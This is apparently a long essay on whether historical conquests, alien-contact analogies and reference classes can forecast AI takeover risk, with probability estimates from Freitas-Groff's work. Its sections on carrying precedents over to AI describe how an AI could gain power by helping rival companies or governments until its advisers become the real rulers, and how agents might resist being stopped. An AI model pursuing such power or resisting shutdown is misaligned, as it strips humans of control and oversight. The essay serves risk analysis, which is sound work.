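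The European lead in technology was probably more than modest. The Aztecs and Incas had no iron weapons or cavalry, both of which armies in Europe and Asia had used for more than two thousand years. In the Indian Ocean the technologies were closer, but the Portuguese had a clear advantage in armed ships and mostly attacked places that ships could reach. A force roughly equal to its opponents overall can still have a decisive lead in the kind of fighting that matters.

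### Disease and allies

Matthew Barnett and others objected that epidemics, not Spanish skill, defeated the Aztecs and Incas. This objection made Kokotajlo hesitate and limit his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew that limit after reading three long history books.

He also pointed out that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that even if an epidemic had killed 90% of a population of several million, hundreds of thousands of people would have remained to face a few hundred Spaniards. But a society that loses 90% of its people can lose more than 90% of its strength, because it may also lose its commanders and its harvest, and the survivors may stop obeying orders.

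Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and found local allies, so the epidemic cannot explain those successes. But it struck before the final siege and killed the Aztecs' new ruler, Cuitláhuac. In Peru an epidemic, probably also smallpox, is thought to have killed the emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and the struggle over the succession became the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Disease probably mattered a great deal in both conquests. European powers controlled little of the African interior until the late nineteenth century, partly because malaria killed Europeans there.

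The small forces also had large armies of local allies. By Kokotajlo's figures, about 1,000 Spaniards joined 80,000 to 200,000 Indigenous warriors in the final attack on Tenochtitlan, making up about 1% of their own side. For the Tlaxcalans, the siege was part of their own long war against the Aztecs, and the Spaniards were useful newcomers. Harrison (2015) warns in *Encountering extraterrestrial intelligence* that many standard histories were written to flatter leaders and tend to omit allies, turncoats and lucky breaks.

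Kokotajlo treats the alliances as part of his argument, since he never claimed that the Spaniards won by force alone. This is a fair answer, but it makes the cases precedents for a small force taking over by joining an existing conflict, not for one defeating a united people. Cortés and his 500 men ended up in control of both sides, and the Spaniards later broke their treaties with the allies who had won the war for them.

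Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler managed to do the same to the Spaniards, who were just as divided. He attributes this partly to cunning but "mostly other things". Those probably included the continued arrival of people from Spain and the epidemics that kept killing the local population. If so, Spanish rule lasted because of advantages that had little to do with Cortés's cleverness.

### The expeditions that failed

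Kokotajlo denies choosing only successes. He argues that three conquests by people from the same small region within a few decades are unlikely to be luck, and that "it's not like the conquistadors had many failed attempts". He also says he had not heard of Afonso when he began writing. He saw a pattern in Cortés and Pizarro, predicted a similar story elsewhere at about that time, and then found one.

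But looking for another conquest can only turn up another success. To learn how often such ventures worked, he would have had to look for attempts. Several well-known ones failed:

| Leader | Place and date | Force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Aden, 1513 | About 20 ships | His men could not take the walls and withdrew |
| Francisco Hernández de Córdoba | Yucatán, 1517 | About 110 men | Maya fighters killed about half of them, and he died of his wounds |
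| Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón | Atlantic coast of North America, 1526 | About 600 settlers | The colony collapsed within months, and about 150 people returned |
| Pánfilo de Narváez | Florida, 1528 | About 300 men on the march inland | Four survivors reached Spanish Mexico eight years later |
| Hernando de Soto | South-east of North America, 1539–43 | More than 600 men | About half survived, and they conquered nothing |

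Adding these five attempts changes the record from three successes in three to three in eight. This is still not a reliable base rate, because the failures are also hand-picked. A proper count would need a rule for what counts as an attempt, and it would include many smaller expeditions, both successful and failed. The three successes are also not fully independent, since Kokotajlo himself thinks Pizarro learned from Cortés.

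The failures are also evidence against experience as the main explanation. De Soto had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru. He had horses, steel weapons and a larger force than Pizarro's, and he took local chiefs hostage as Pizarro had done with the emperor. Narváez had commanded the army sent to arrest Cortés. In Chile, Pedro de Valdivia, another veteran of Peru, founded several towns before the Mapuche killed him in 1553. The Mapuche learned to fight on horseback, drove the Spaniards out of most of their southern towns after 1598, and stayed independent until the 1880s.

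One likely reason is that people across a wide area obeyed the Aztec and Inca rulers. An invader who captured such a ruler could issue orders through the existing system. The Mapuche had no single ruler to capture, and de Soto's hostages each governed only a small territory. The Spaniards also had less reason to persist in North America, where the prospects of finding gold and silver were poor.

None of this refutes Kokotajlo's stated conclusion. One good example is enough to show that something is "occasionally possible", and Cortés comes close to being one. But the failures matter for estimating how probable a takeover is.

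### Columbus and the search for extraterrestrials

People who search for signals from other civilisations have argued over the same history for decades. *Imaginative Cosmos* (Charbonneau, 2021) describes how NASA began a search on 12 October 1992, exactly 500 years after Columbus reached the Americas, and used the anniversary in its publicity. This comparison put humans in the role of the explorers. The astronomer Carl Sagan objected at the opening ceremony that there was much about the voyage to regret.

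In a remark quoted in Notre Dame Magazine's *Are We Alone?*, the physicist Stephen Hawking said that if aliens visited humans, the result would be like Columbus's landing, "which didn't turn out well for the Native Americans".

The anthropologist Kathryn Denning thinks such historical comparisons are a poor model for contact with extraterrestrials. Hickman and Boatright (2017), in *Stranger danger*, report her view that the encounters of the early modern era may look less bad in the long run, because they produced hybrid societies valuable in their own right. They reply that there are no Guanches, the original people of the Canary Islands, or Tasmanians left to dispute this. They overstate the case, since thousands of people today identify as Aboriginal Tasmanians and many Canary Islanders have Guanche ancestors. But they are right to object, because a judgement made centuries later leaves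 out the people with the most reason to complain, those who died while the hybrid societies were forming.

Hickman and Boatright compiled a table of encounters that ended badly, including Europeans with Native Americans, modern humans with Neanderthals, and brown rats with the tuatara, a reptile from New Zealand. The table cannot show how often encounters end badly, because they chose only cases that did. They sort the cases by whether each side had human-level intelligence and by how closely the two sides were related. None of the cases involves two unrelated species that both have human-level intelligence, as first contact with extraterrestrials would. Hickman and Boatright also acknowledge that every case involved life from Earth and physical contact, but they still think policymakers should pay attention to these cases, because no other empirical evidence exists.

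Denning also objects, as Charbonneau explains, that scientists merge many different human histories into a single story of progress. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued that since humans had colonised every part of the globe they could, at least one alien civilisation would have colonised the galaxy by now. Charbonneau points out that only some human cultures set out to colonise others. Hart treated colonisers as typical of advanced societies, so he predicted expansion from a sample he had defined by expansion. The historian William McNeill reacted similarly when Sagan invited him to a conference on extraterrestrials in 1971. He saw complexity and accident in what the scientists considered a predictable route to technological civilisation.

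A 1961 report for NASA by the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, said that many societies had "disintegrated" after meeting unfamiliar ones with different ideas, and that those that survived usually had to change their values and behaviour. Steven Dick quotes the report in his history of the subject in *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication*, a NASA book edited by Vakoch (2014). He remarks that the claim needed evidence, which the report's short passage did not provide.

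In 1991 and 1992, NASA held workshops on the cultural side of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. A group of mostly historians recommended studying how ideas pass within and between cultures "in preference to analogies based on physical encounters", and treating all such comparisons as rough guides, because astronomers expect to detect a radio signal, not a ship. A civilisation hundreds of light years away can't bring smallpox or take hostages, and it may have died out before its message arrives.

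The usual example of one society learning from another without meeting it is medieval Europe's recovery of ancient Greek learning. Islamic scholars had preserved Greek works on science and philosophy, and European scholars learned from these works centuries after their authors had died. The anthropologist Ben Finney and the historian Jerry Bentley warn that this example may be too encouraging, because European scholars could get the works from people who could already read them. Modern scholars couldn't read Egyptian hieroglyphs until they had the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same text in a language they knew, and an alien message might not come with anything similar.

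Harrison also distinguishes physical encounters from the spread of ideas, and notes that an idea may take centuries to have its full effect. But he thinks it would be premature to give up on the history of physical encounters, even though astronomers consider a visit unlikely. The historians' advice was sensible because they chose their comparison cases by asking how contact would happen. Doing so narrows the choice of cases but does not solve the reference-class problem, which is that one event belongs to many classes with different base rates.

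### Which features could carry over to AI

Contact with AI has features of both of the historians' categories. AI systems pass on ideas through text and conversation, but they can also act, by writing software, sending messages and running machines. Unlike a signal from a distant star, which can influence only people who decide to decode it, an AI system can tailor what it says to the person it is talking to and act on the reply.

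Of the features of these conquests, the role of local allies applies best to AI. Companies and governments compete with each other, and each may accept help from a capable AI to avoid falling behind, much as the Tlaxcalans accepted Spanish help against the Aztecs. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers. The AI needs only enough people who follow its advice, not an army of its own. We can't tell from the conquests, or from the animal record, whether an AI would have goals that led it to take power this way.

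Kokotajlo also thinks AIs could take over while competing fiercely with one another, as the conquistadors did. This is less certain, because rival conquistadors still shared a language, a religion and an interest in Spanish rule. AI systems might have no such common interest, and some might side with people.

The stronger party's choices could also matter in contact with a powerful AI. Most deaths after contact in the Amazon were not deliberate, and steady care prevented many such deaths. If an AI caused harm as a side effect, it or the people running it could likewise prevent much of that harm by making the effort. The Yora were safe only while their carers stayed, so a promising first few months with a powerful AI would be weak evidence about later years.

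Historical death rates from disease are not a useful base rate for contact with AI. European diseases spread without anyone planning it, because the same germs could infect people on both sides. AI systems carry no germs. Someone could use an AI to design a pathogen, or an AI could design one itself, and the pathogen would not harm the AI. But this would take a deliberate act, and the share of Native Americans who died of smallpox and measles does not indicate how likely such an act is.

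Spanish colonists wanted labour and tribute, which gave them a reason to keep some of their subjects alive, even though they often worked them to death. An AI that could run an economy without people would not have that reason. For now, though, AI systems need people to supply electricity, make chips and repair machines, whereas Cortés could get food from the country he was invading and from his allies.

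The Inca emperor Atahualpa had to judge Pizarro's intentions from a few messages and a meeting, and he misjudged them. Developers, by contrast, can test an AI system before they release it. But AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they start out knowing far more about people than Cortés knew about Mexico. In Kokotajlo's account, the invaders won despite their ignorance, which an AI might not share.

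None of these cases involved a side that could outthink every human on the other. AI that could do so would belong in the empty box in Hickman and Boatright's table. The conquests are still evidence that a limited advantage is sometimes enough to take control of a much larger society.

Unlike the societies in Brazil, humanity has eight billion people and is not at risk of dying out through a few unlucky deaths. But some of those societies recovered partly by merging with their neighbours, and others survived because outsiders sent doctors. Humanity has no neighbours to join and no third party to ask for help, unless some of the AI systems take that role.

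## The reference-class problem

Weaker parties fared differently in the records of extinct animals and conquered societies, and a forecaster has to decide which record, if either, applies to AI. Advanced AI also resembles earlier inventions, such as electricity, and its arrival resembles the many predicted apocalypses that never came. Choosing a reference class is hard even in much simpler cases, and philosophers have argued about how to do it since the nineteenth century.

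### One event, many classes

The logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance* (first published in 1866). Every person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. In Venn's invented example, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but benefits nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). Both figures can be true, but they support opposite conclusions about whether John Smith, who is English and has consumption, should go.

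In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith, that would be English people with consumption. But if too few of them have moved to Madeira, this rule doesn't determine whether to use the figure for English people or for people with consumption, because neither class contains the other.

Reichenbach pointed out that the two rates do not determine the rate for people who belong to both classes. Suppose that moving to Madeira helped 100 of 1,000 English people and harmed the rest, and that it harmed 100 of 1,000 people with consumption and helped the rest. If 50 people belong to both groups, all 50 could be among the 100 English people it helped, or all 50 could be among the 100 people with consumption it harmed. The success rate for people like Smith could therefore be anything from 0%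 to 100%.

Many philosophers considered this a problem only for frequentists, who define probability as how often an event occurs in a class. Alan Hájek disagreed in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), where he argued that every informative theory of probability has its own version:

- The classical theory counts equally possible cases, and the count depends on how someone divides up the possibilities.
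- On the logical theory, probability measures how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, which depends on what evidence someone includes and how they describe it.
- The propensity theory treats probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, so someone has to say which features define the set-up.
- Subjectivists treat probability as a person's degree of belief. They can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, but Hájek objects that it is then unclear why anyone should let such probabilities guide their decisions. If subjectivists require beliefs to match known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies.

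People who describe their probability of an AI catastrophe as just a personal degree of belief still face the reference-class problem if they want others to act on that probability.

Hájek's partial solution is to treat all probabilities as conditional. The probability that Madeira will harm Smith is 90% given that he is English and 10% given that he has consumption, and the two do not conflict. This removes the puzzle about which is his "real" probability, but Hájek concedes that Smith still has to decide which one to act on.

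### Five classes for advanced AI

People have placed humanity's meeting with advanced AI in at least five classes. For each, the table gives the usual outcome and a narrower class that is more like the AI case.

| Reference class | Usual outcome | Narrower class | Cases in the narrower class |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technologies | Societies coped, often after much harm | Technologies that could kill most of humanity | A handful, such as nuclear weapons |
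| New dominant species | Many large animals died out | Meetings with a weaker species that also made tools | Neanderthals and perhaps a few other kinds of human |
| Colonial contact | The weaker society lost many people and usually its independence | Contacts in which one side could outthink everyone on the other | None |
| Failed prophecies of a new world | Nothing happened | Predictions based on a technology that already worked and was improving fast | Many, but nobody has a full list |
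| Tools built by their users | Users kept control, apart from accidents | Tools more capable than their users in most areas of possible conflict | None |

Predictions from different reference classes range from no event to the loss of most of the weaker party. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) used several classes to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2070, and the results ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Experts also disagree about which class is right. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a normal technology that will spread slowly, and the forecasting group AI Futures Project replied to them in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

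The class of failed prophecies consists of predictions, unlike the other four, which consist of meetings or inventions. It is at best evidence about whether advanced AI will arrive, not about what would happen to people if it did. A forecaster could therefore accept both the record of failed prophecies and the record of colonial contact without contradiction. The class is also biased because it includes only predictions that failed. A fair version would include every prediction of a transformed world, including those that came true.

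Narrowing a class makes it more relevant but leaves fewer cases. A forecaster might start with all new technologies, of which there are thousands. Few of them make decisions, so the forecaster keeps only those that do, such as thermostats, autopilots and programs that trade shares. Most of these follow simple rules, so the forecaster keeps only the ones that beat the best people in their field, such as chess programs. But a chess program has no influence outside chess. If the forecaster keeps only systems that are more capable than humans across most domains in which the two could conflict, no cases are left. The statistics become useless before that point, because a class with two members can only give a rate of 0%, 50% or 100%.

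Under Reichenbach's rule, the forecaster would then go back to a broader class with better statistics, but there are several to choose from. Neither technologies nor dominant species is a class that contains the other, just as with English people and people with consumption. The forecaster has no statistics for the overlap, because nothing has yet been both a technology and a dominant species. As with Smith, the rates for the two classes don't determine the rate for things that belong to both, so advanced AI could be safer or more dangerous than either record suggests.

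### What makes an analogy good evidence

With so few close cases, people who predict contact from history are mostly reasoning by analogy. They infer that two things that are alike in some ways are alike in another. Counting similarities is not a sound way to judge such an argument. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, Paul Bartha's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example from Peter Achinstein. Being the same colour and being the same length follow the same logical rules. For instance, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to think that lines of the same length do.

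Mary Hesse offered a better method in her book *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces her simplest example, in which someone wonders whether there are humans on the Moon:

| Earth | Moon |
|---|---|
| Spherical | Spherical |
| Atmosphere | No atmosphere |
| Humans | ? |

The rows of the table show how the Earth and the Moon are alike or different, and the columns show how the features of each are connected. Hesse requires the connections within a column to be causal. Humans need air, so the Moon's lack of an atmosphere rules out their living there. The Moon's round shape makes no difference, because roundness is not what allows people to live on the Earth.

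Hesse set three requirements for a good analogical argument. The two things must share observable features, those features must be causally connected to the predicted feature, and there must be no known essential difference between the two things. Bartha took the causal requirement as the starting point for his dissertation, *Analogical Reasoning and Plausibility in the Sciences*, but he considers all three too strict. For example, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including the colour of its light and its crooked path. Pointed metal attracts electricity, so in 1749 he predicted that it would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to pointed metal.

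Franklin used the analogy to decide what to test and then called for the experiment. Nobody can safely test what happens when humanity meets a far more capable agent, so his success does not help much with AI. Forecasters who have to rely on an analogy without such a test need Hesse's causal requirement more than Franklin did.

Bartha also objects that what counts as an essential difference depends on the conclusion. AI's lack of germs is essential when predicting how many people would die of disease after contact, but it matters much less when predicting whether a newcomer could gain power by taking sides in a local war.

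A closer resemblance can even make an argument worse. Microbes found in frozen Antarctic lakes suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars resembles Antarctica more closely now than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that life was more likely then, because cold makes life harder. Similarly, AIs that resembled human conquerors more closely would not necessarily be more dangerous. If they fought one another as conquerors did, for example, people might find them easier to resist.

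The philosopher John Norton concludes that no general rule separates good analogies from bad ones, and that each analogy depends on facts about its own subject. Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal logic of analogy. But Hesse and Bartha's work offers a question to ask about any precedent: were the features it shares with the new case the ones that produced the outcome?

Every base rate depends on a mechanistic judgement about which shared features make cases comparable. In the comparison with gorillas, the shared feature is a gap in intelligence. But gorillas declined because people hunted them and cleared their forests. Intelligence made this possible, but people also had to want the meat and the land. Counting more species cannot show whether an AI would want things that humans need.

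The same is true of the hospital forecast. HM Treasury puts specialist hospitals in a different class from standard buildings because it believes unusual designs cause delays. Officials can check this judgement against records of finished buildings, but nobody has records showing which features of past encounters would matter with AI.

### Reference class tennis

The problem became a running argument on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning whose members often discuss AI. In late 2009 a member called taw posted *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, which puts climate scientists in three classes and reaches a different conclusion for each. In taw's view, they are probably right as mainstream scientists, much more likely to be wrong as researchers in a highly politicised field, and almost certainly wrong as scientific prophets of doom. Taw's descriptions of the last two classes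 were open to dispute. Taw could find no clear criterion for choosing between the three and thought the difficulty disappeared only when people agreed on a class in advance, as they can for the costs of public projects.

One reader asked whether a bear is dangerous, given that most land mammals are not but most predators are. Another joked that most predators are tiny insects, and a third pointed out that hippopotamuses, which eat plants, kill many people in Africa. Anyone who meets a bear can judge the danger from its teeth and claws and from knowing what bears do with them, without settling which class it belongs to.

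In January 2010, taw used a reference class to dismiss the Singularity, the idea that AI will improve itself so quickly that it transforms the world. Taw classed it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and put their success rate at 0%. Taw treated cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, similarly and invited readers to find a reference class in which these ideas did well.

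Readers found several reference classes, and many of their answers are in the thread *Meta question here*. One suggested class was things that people said science would never do, such as building flying machines or turning one element into another. Other readers pointed out that the Industrial Revolution did bring a new world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded LessWrong and written at length about the dangers of AI, put taw's own scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, and gave that class a success rate of zero as well.

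Taw's 0% also reflects a selection effect. When a predicted transformation comes true, people remember it as a forecast or an invention, so the predictions they still call prophecies are mostly failures. One reader noted that predictions of human extinction are an extreme case, because nobody would be alive to record a correct one.

One reader in the thread explained that reference classes work because people who group things by visible features usually also group them by the hidden features that determine what happens. Cryonics promises long life, as religious afterlives do, but it has a scientific basis, as heart transplants do. Choosing between these classes means deciding which hidden features matter. Another reader suggested that a good class should be "hard to vary". If small changes to its definition reverse the prediction, the forecaster can choose the answer by adjusting the definition.

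Yudkowsky replied in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He described the experiments that had made people trust the outside view. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When the researchers asked when they usually finished such work, they said one day before. In another, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average.

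Yudkowsky accepts that these students and shoppers should have relied on their past record. Each new essay is like another ball drawn from the same barrel, because it differs from the earlier essays no more than they differ from one another, and similar forces affect them all. This is close to what statisticians call exchangeability, which holds when we know of no difference between the new case and the past ones that affects the outcome.

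Self-improving AI does not belong to a set of closely similar past cases. The economist Robin Hanson grouped it with four earlier changes in the rate of growth. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters every 230,000 years, and the population of farmers every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson extrapolated to a next stage in which the economy would double every week or two. Yudkowsky could just as easily have compared self-improving AI with the origin of life, and he argued that people would find a matching class afterwards whatever happened. He called this "reference class tennis" and preferred to reason about causes, even if that produced only weak and vague predictions.

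Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion. He saw the inside and outside views as two ends of a scale and thought the real issue was whether a forecaster's concepts were well grounded. He held that concepts such as "self-improving" needed a track record too.

The two also disagreed about contact with extraterrestrials. Hanson thought past contacts were the obvious reference class. Yudkowsky asked why Hanson didn't instead plot how contacts had become more peaceful as technology advanced, and extend the line to extremely peaceful aliens. Hanson's approach uses the average outcome of past contacts, while the alternative Yudkowsky raised uses the trend. To choose between them, a forecaster needs to know why contacts became more peaceful, if they did, and whether the cause would also affect aliens.

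Yudkowsky is right that experiments on essays and shopping cannot show that reference classes work for AI, but his objection does not show that causal reasoning works any better. In the comments on taw's first post, one reader had asked whether there was any evidence that weak causal predictions beat chance in unfamiliar cases, and another wanted a systematic record of past forecasts to test this.

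### Should people stop saying "outside view"?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had used Cortés and Pizarro as precedents for an AI takeover, later argued that the phrase "outside view" did more harm than good. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), he lists many things people meant by it, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, and distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. One well-known model of when advanced AI would arrive is on both this list and his list of things people called the inside view.

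Kokotajlo worries that people give anything called an "outside view" the same trust that reference classes gained through careful studies. Someone had told him that people have to use the outside view to understand advanced AI takeoff because nobody has seen it happen. He thought this was backwards, because the outside view would be far more useful if many such cases existed. He asked people to name their actual method instead of using the term.

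His list of methods includes analogy, which he describes as a reference class with lower standards because it allows fewer cases and weaker similarities. By that description, his own argument from three conquistadors is an analogy, as are most comparisons between AI and past contacts.

A later reviewer objected that people misuse many good words, including "truth", and that a temporary ban on a word can clear up confusion but a permanent one goes too far. Kokotajlo called the temporary ban sensible but stood by the permanent one. Another commenter kept using the terms because they mark a real difference between looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms. That difference is useful, but someone who says "on the outside view" still needs to say which cases they counted.

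### "But AI is different"

Yudkowsky complained that people use reference classes to shut down arguments about AI. In 2026 a writer called AgentMa made the opposite complaint, that people who fear AI can dismiss any precedent by saying that AI is different. AgentMa (2026), in *But AI is Different*, gives three examples:

- People have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, which suggests that they can control AI. The usual reply is that superintelligence would be more capable and more alien than any enslaved population.
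- Humans and chimpanzees do not single-mindedly pursue one goal, so there is little reason to expect AI to. The reply is that a sufficiently intelligent system would find ways to do so.
- AgentMa saw no sign in May 2026 that AI systems were improving themselves, and thought that a shortage of computing power held them back. The reply is that a system slightly more capable than humans would get round limits that look fixed to us.

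In each case, the person replying imagines a future system powerful enough to invalidate the comparison. They can treat superintelligence as outside every sample, assume that enough intelligence removes any obstacle, and add whatever differences the argument requires. No evidence about present systems can then count against their argument. AgentMa thinks this explains why well-informed people with the same facts can put the risk anywhere from 1% to 50%.

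AgentMa also argues that abstract arguments about unprecedented events have a poor record. Historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even though they have full archives, so people should be less confident about predicting an unfamiliar system by abstract reasoning alone. The post quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the Russian revolutionaries, who debated the working class and the laws of history at length but overlooked the importance of markets and dispersed knowledge to economic growth. People who debate AI may likewise be asking the wrong questions.

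The complaint fairly describes some arguments, but the precedents are less solid than AgentMa suggests. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue revolted in 1791 and founded the independent state of Haiti in 1804, so control over coerced populations has sometimes failed completely. The third example relies on the state of AI in a particular month, so new evidence can overturn it. The poor record of abstract arguments is itself a base rate, but AgentMa gives only a few examples of failure, without counting successes or saying which arguments belong in the class.

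A reader called Vivek S replied that historical data suit some questions better than others. Past technologies are a good guide to how quickly businesses will adopt AI, but a poor one to whether AI will automate all intellectual work. Electricity, television and the internet did not automate it, but AI has a much clearer way of doing so. Vivek S sees no good alternative to conceptual reasoning about whether AI will disempower humanity, but accepts that such reasoning can easily go wrong in either direction.

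Vivek S's distinction is useful because it makes the choice of method depend on the question. The speed of adoption depends largely on things that have not changed, such as how long companies take to reorganise and train their staff. Whether people stay in control depends on what the AI can do, which has changed the most.

### When leaving a class is justified

The claim that a case is different is sometimes correct. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The record supported him, because physicists had always put more energy into splitting atoms than they got out. Within days, Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split more atoms. His idea gave a reason to think future attempts could be different, because it explained why earlier ones had failed and identified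 what physicists needed to find, an element that releases more neutrons than it absorbs when it splits. In 1939 experiments showed that uranium does this.

Investors in the late 1990s similarly said that the old rules did not apply to internet companies. They were right that the internet was new, but many could not explain how it would let a company survive without profits.

These cases suggest a test. Someone who says that AI does not belong in a reference class should be able to:

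1. name a specific feature that AI has and the past cases lacked, so that others can check it
2. explain how the outcome in the past cases depended on the absence of that feature
3. say which way the difference should move the prediction
4. say what evidence would change their mind.

Szilard could have met all four conditions. The reply that a superhuman system will get round any limit on its growth meets only the third, because it doesn't identify a limit or a way round it. Someone could improve it by arguing, for example, that AI will find methods that need much less computing power. Researchers could then measure how much computing power new systems need to match older ones.

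People can also use the test to reject a frightening reference class. For example, they can exclude the epidemics that followed contact in the Amazon because AI carries no germs.

There is a good case for excluding AI agents from the reference class of tools built by their users, although that class is reassuring. People kept control of hammers and tractors partly because these could not make plans or act on them. AI agents can do both, as anyone can check by giving one a task, so people are more likely to lose control of them than the record of tools suggests. Evidence that people can reliably stop highly capable agents, even when the agents have reasons to resist, would weaken this case.

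If a forecaster stops classifying AI as a tool, the reassuring base rate for tools no longer applies, but that alone doesn't justify using an alarming one. To classify AI with dominant species, the forecaster would have to show that it shares the features that made humans dangerous to other animals.

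## Attempts to turn the past cases into a probability

A forecaster who can't decide which reference class fits AI can combine rates from several classes. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) does this for superhuman AGI. Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk, gave the work a second prize of $37,500 in its AI Worldviews Contest. Freitas-Groff offers the results as priors, starting points that people should adjust in light of other arguments.

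### Six classes and two outcomes

Freitas-Groff considers two outcomes, human extinction and AI takeover, and measures takeover as the share of the resources otherwise available to humans that AI ends up controlling. Disempowerment is broader than extinction but narrower than takeover, which includes a future in which AI runs much of the economy but does what people want. Freitas-Groff expects the probability of an existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, to lie between the probabilities of extinction and takeover.

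The table shows the results for the first 50 years of superhuman AI. It gives two kinds of average for extinction because the two differ so much.

| Reference class | What the class counts | Extinction, arithmetic mean | Extinction, geometric mean | Takeover, arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Species that died out, and resources that other species lost, after a more capable species appeared | 6.69% | 0.524% | 5.99% |
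| Known extinction risks | Published estimates for asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and other threats | 0.00539% | 0.000365% | No estimate |
| Governments and corporations | Their share of spending, jobs and assets | No estimate | No estimate | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | Threatening inventions that caused extinction, and major inventions that transformed the world | 3.94% | 2.78% | 13.67% |
| AI systems to date | Deaths in AI incidents, and the share of work that AI could automate | 0.0718% | 0.139% | 30.5% |
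| Product defects | Recalls of cars and meat, and safety problems with drugs | 2.29% | 0.0645% | No estimate |
| All classes combined | | 3.75% | 0.0322% | 15.7% |

Estimates of the probability of human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the reference classes. For AI control of current human resources, the estimates range from 5% to 60%, with an average of about 16% to 26%. Freitas-Groff had not expected takeover to look so much more likely than extinction.

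The weights come from judgement. Freitas-Groff starts with equal weights, reduces them for estimates that largely repeat one another, and occasionally raises them where the case for a class seems strong. The species class gets the most weight, known extinction risks come next, and the other classes get far less. The estimates from the two leading classes differ by a factor of more than 1,200, so their relative weights greatly affect the result. An average of only these two would be about 6% if the species class had 90% of the weight, and about 0.7% if it had 10%.

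Freitas-Groff includes the known risks because AI is another thing people argue could cause extinction, and because killing every human is hard whatever the cause. But unlike an asteroid, an AI with a reason to kill people might look for survivors, so Freitas-Groff expects this class to give too low a probability of extinction from AI.

In the takeover column, the 20% for governments and corporations is a share of resources, while the 13.67% for inventions is the chance that a major invention transforms the world. Freitas-Groff admits that these are quite different but averages them. Governments and corporations also consist of people, so it is unclear what they have taken from anyone. One input is the 99.9% of people who are citizens of some country, few of whom would say their country had taken them over.

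Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough, and some of the arithmetic is hard to follow. The 30.5% figure for AI's share of the economy is lower than every estimate listed for it, so it can't be an ordinary average of them.

### How one figure is made

The 6.69% for newly capable species starts from 17 estimates of how often such a species drives another to extinction.

Four of the figures Freitas-Groff uses are for mammal losses that humans caused or are expected to cause: 50% for megafauna species, 67% for megafauna genera, 34.1% for large and medium-sized mammals, and 15.9% for all mammal species over the next century.

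Ten more estimates come from dividing those four. Humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused. The average great ape species has therefore wiped out 50% ÷ 8 = 6.25% of megafauna species. Humans are also one of about 450 species of primate, which gives an average of 0.11%. For genera, the divisor is four for great apes and 72 for primates.

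The last three estimates concern invasive mammals, such as predators that people brought to islands. Each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, but new herbivores did not raise it. The third estimate is 0.3%.

The division affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. The megafauna figure changes by a factor of up to 450 depending on whether AI is grouped with humans, great apes or primates. A good argument against dividing is that superhuman AGI would, by definition, be more capable than everything that came before it, which was true of humans but not of the other apes. Freitas-Groff recognises that humans may be a special case because they are the most intelligent species, and that the averages could therefore understate the threat from AI.

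The weighted arithmetic mean of the 17 estimates is 8.91%. This figure covers the whole time a capable species exists, so Freitas-Groff adjusts it to a 50-year period in two ways. If AI changes the world no faster than a biological species does, the human-based estimates fall to zero, because humans drove nothing to extinction in their first 50 years. If the speed of change depends on computation, the full estimates apply, because AI could do as much computing in 50 years as humanity has done in its history. Combining the two adjustments reduces the mean by a quarter, to 6.69%.

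The geometric mean uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. To combine n estimates with equal weights, a forecaster multiplies their odds, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. Two of the estimates above, 50% and 0.11%, show how this differs from the arithmetic mean:

- The arithmetic mean is (50% + 0.11%) ÷ 2, or about 25%.
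- The odds are 1 and 0.0011. The square root of their product is 0.033, which is a probability of about 3.2%.

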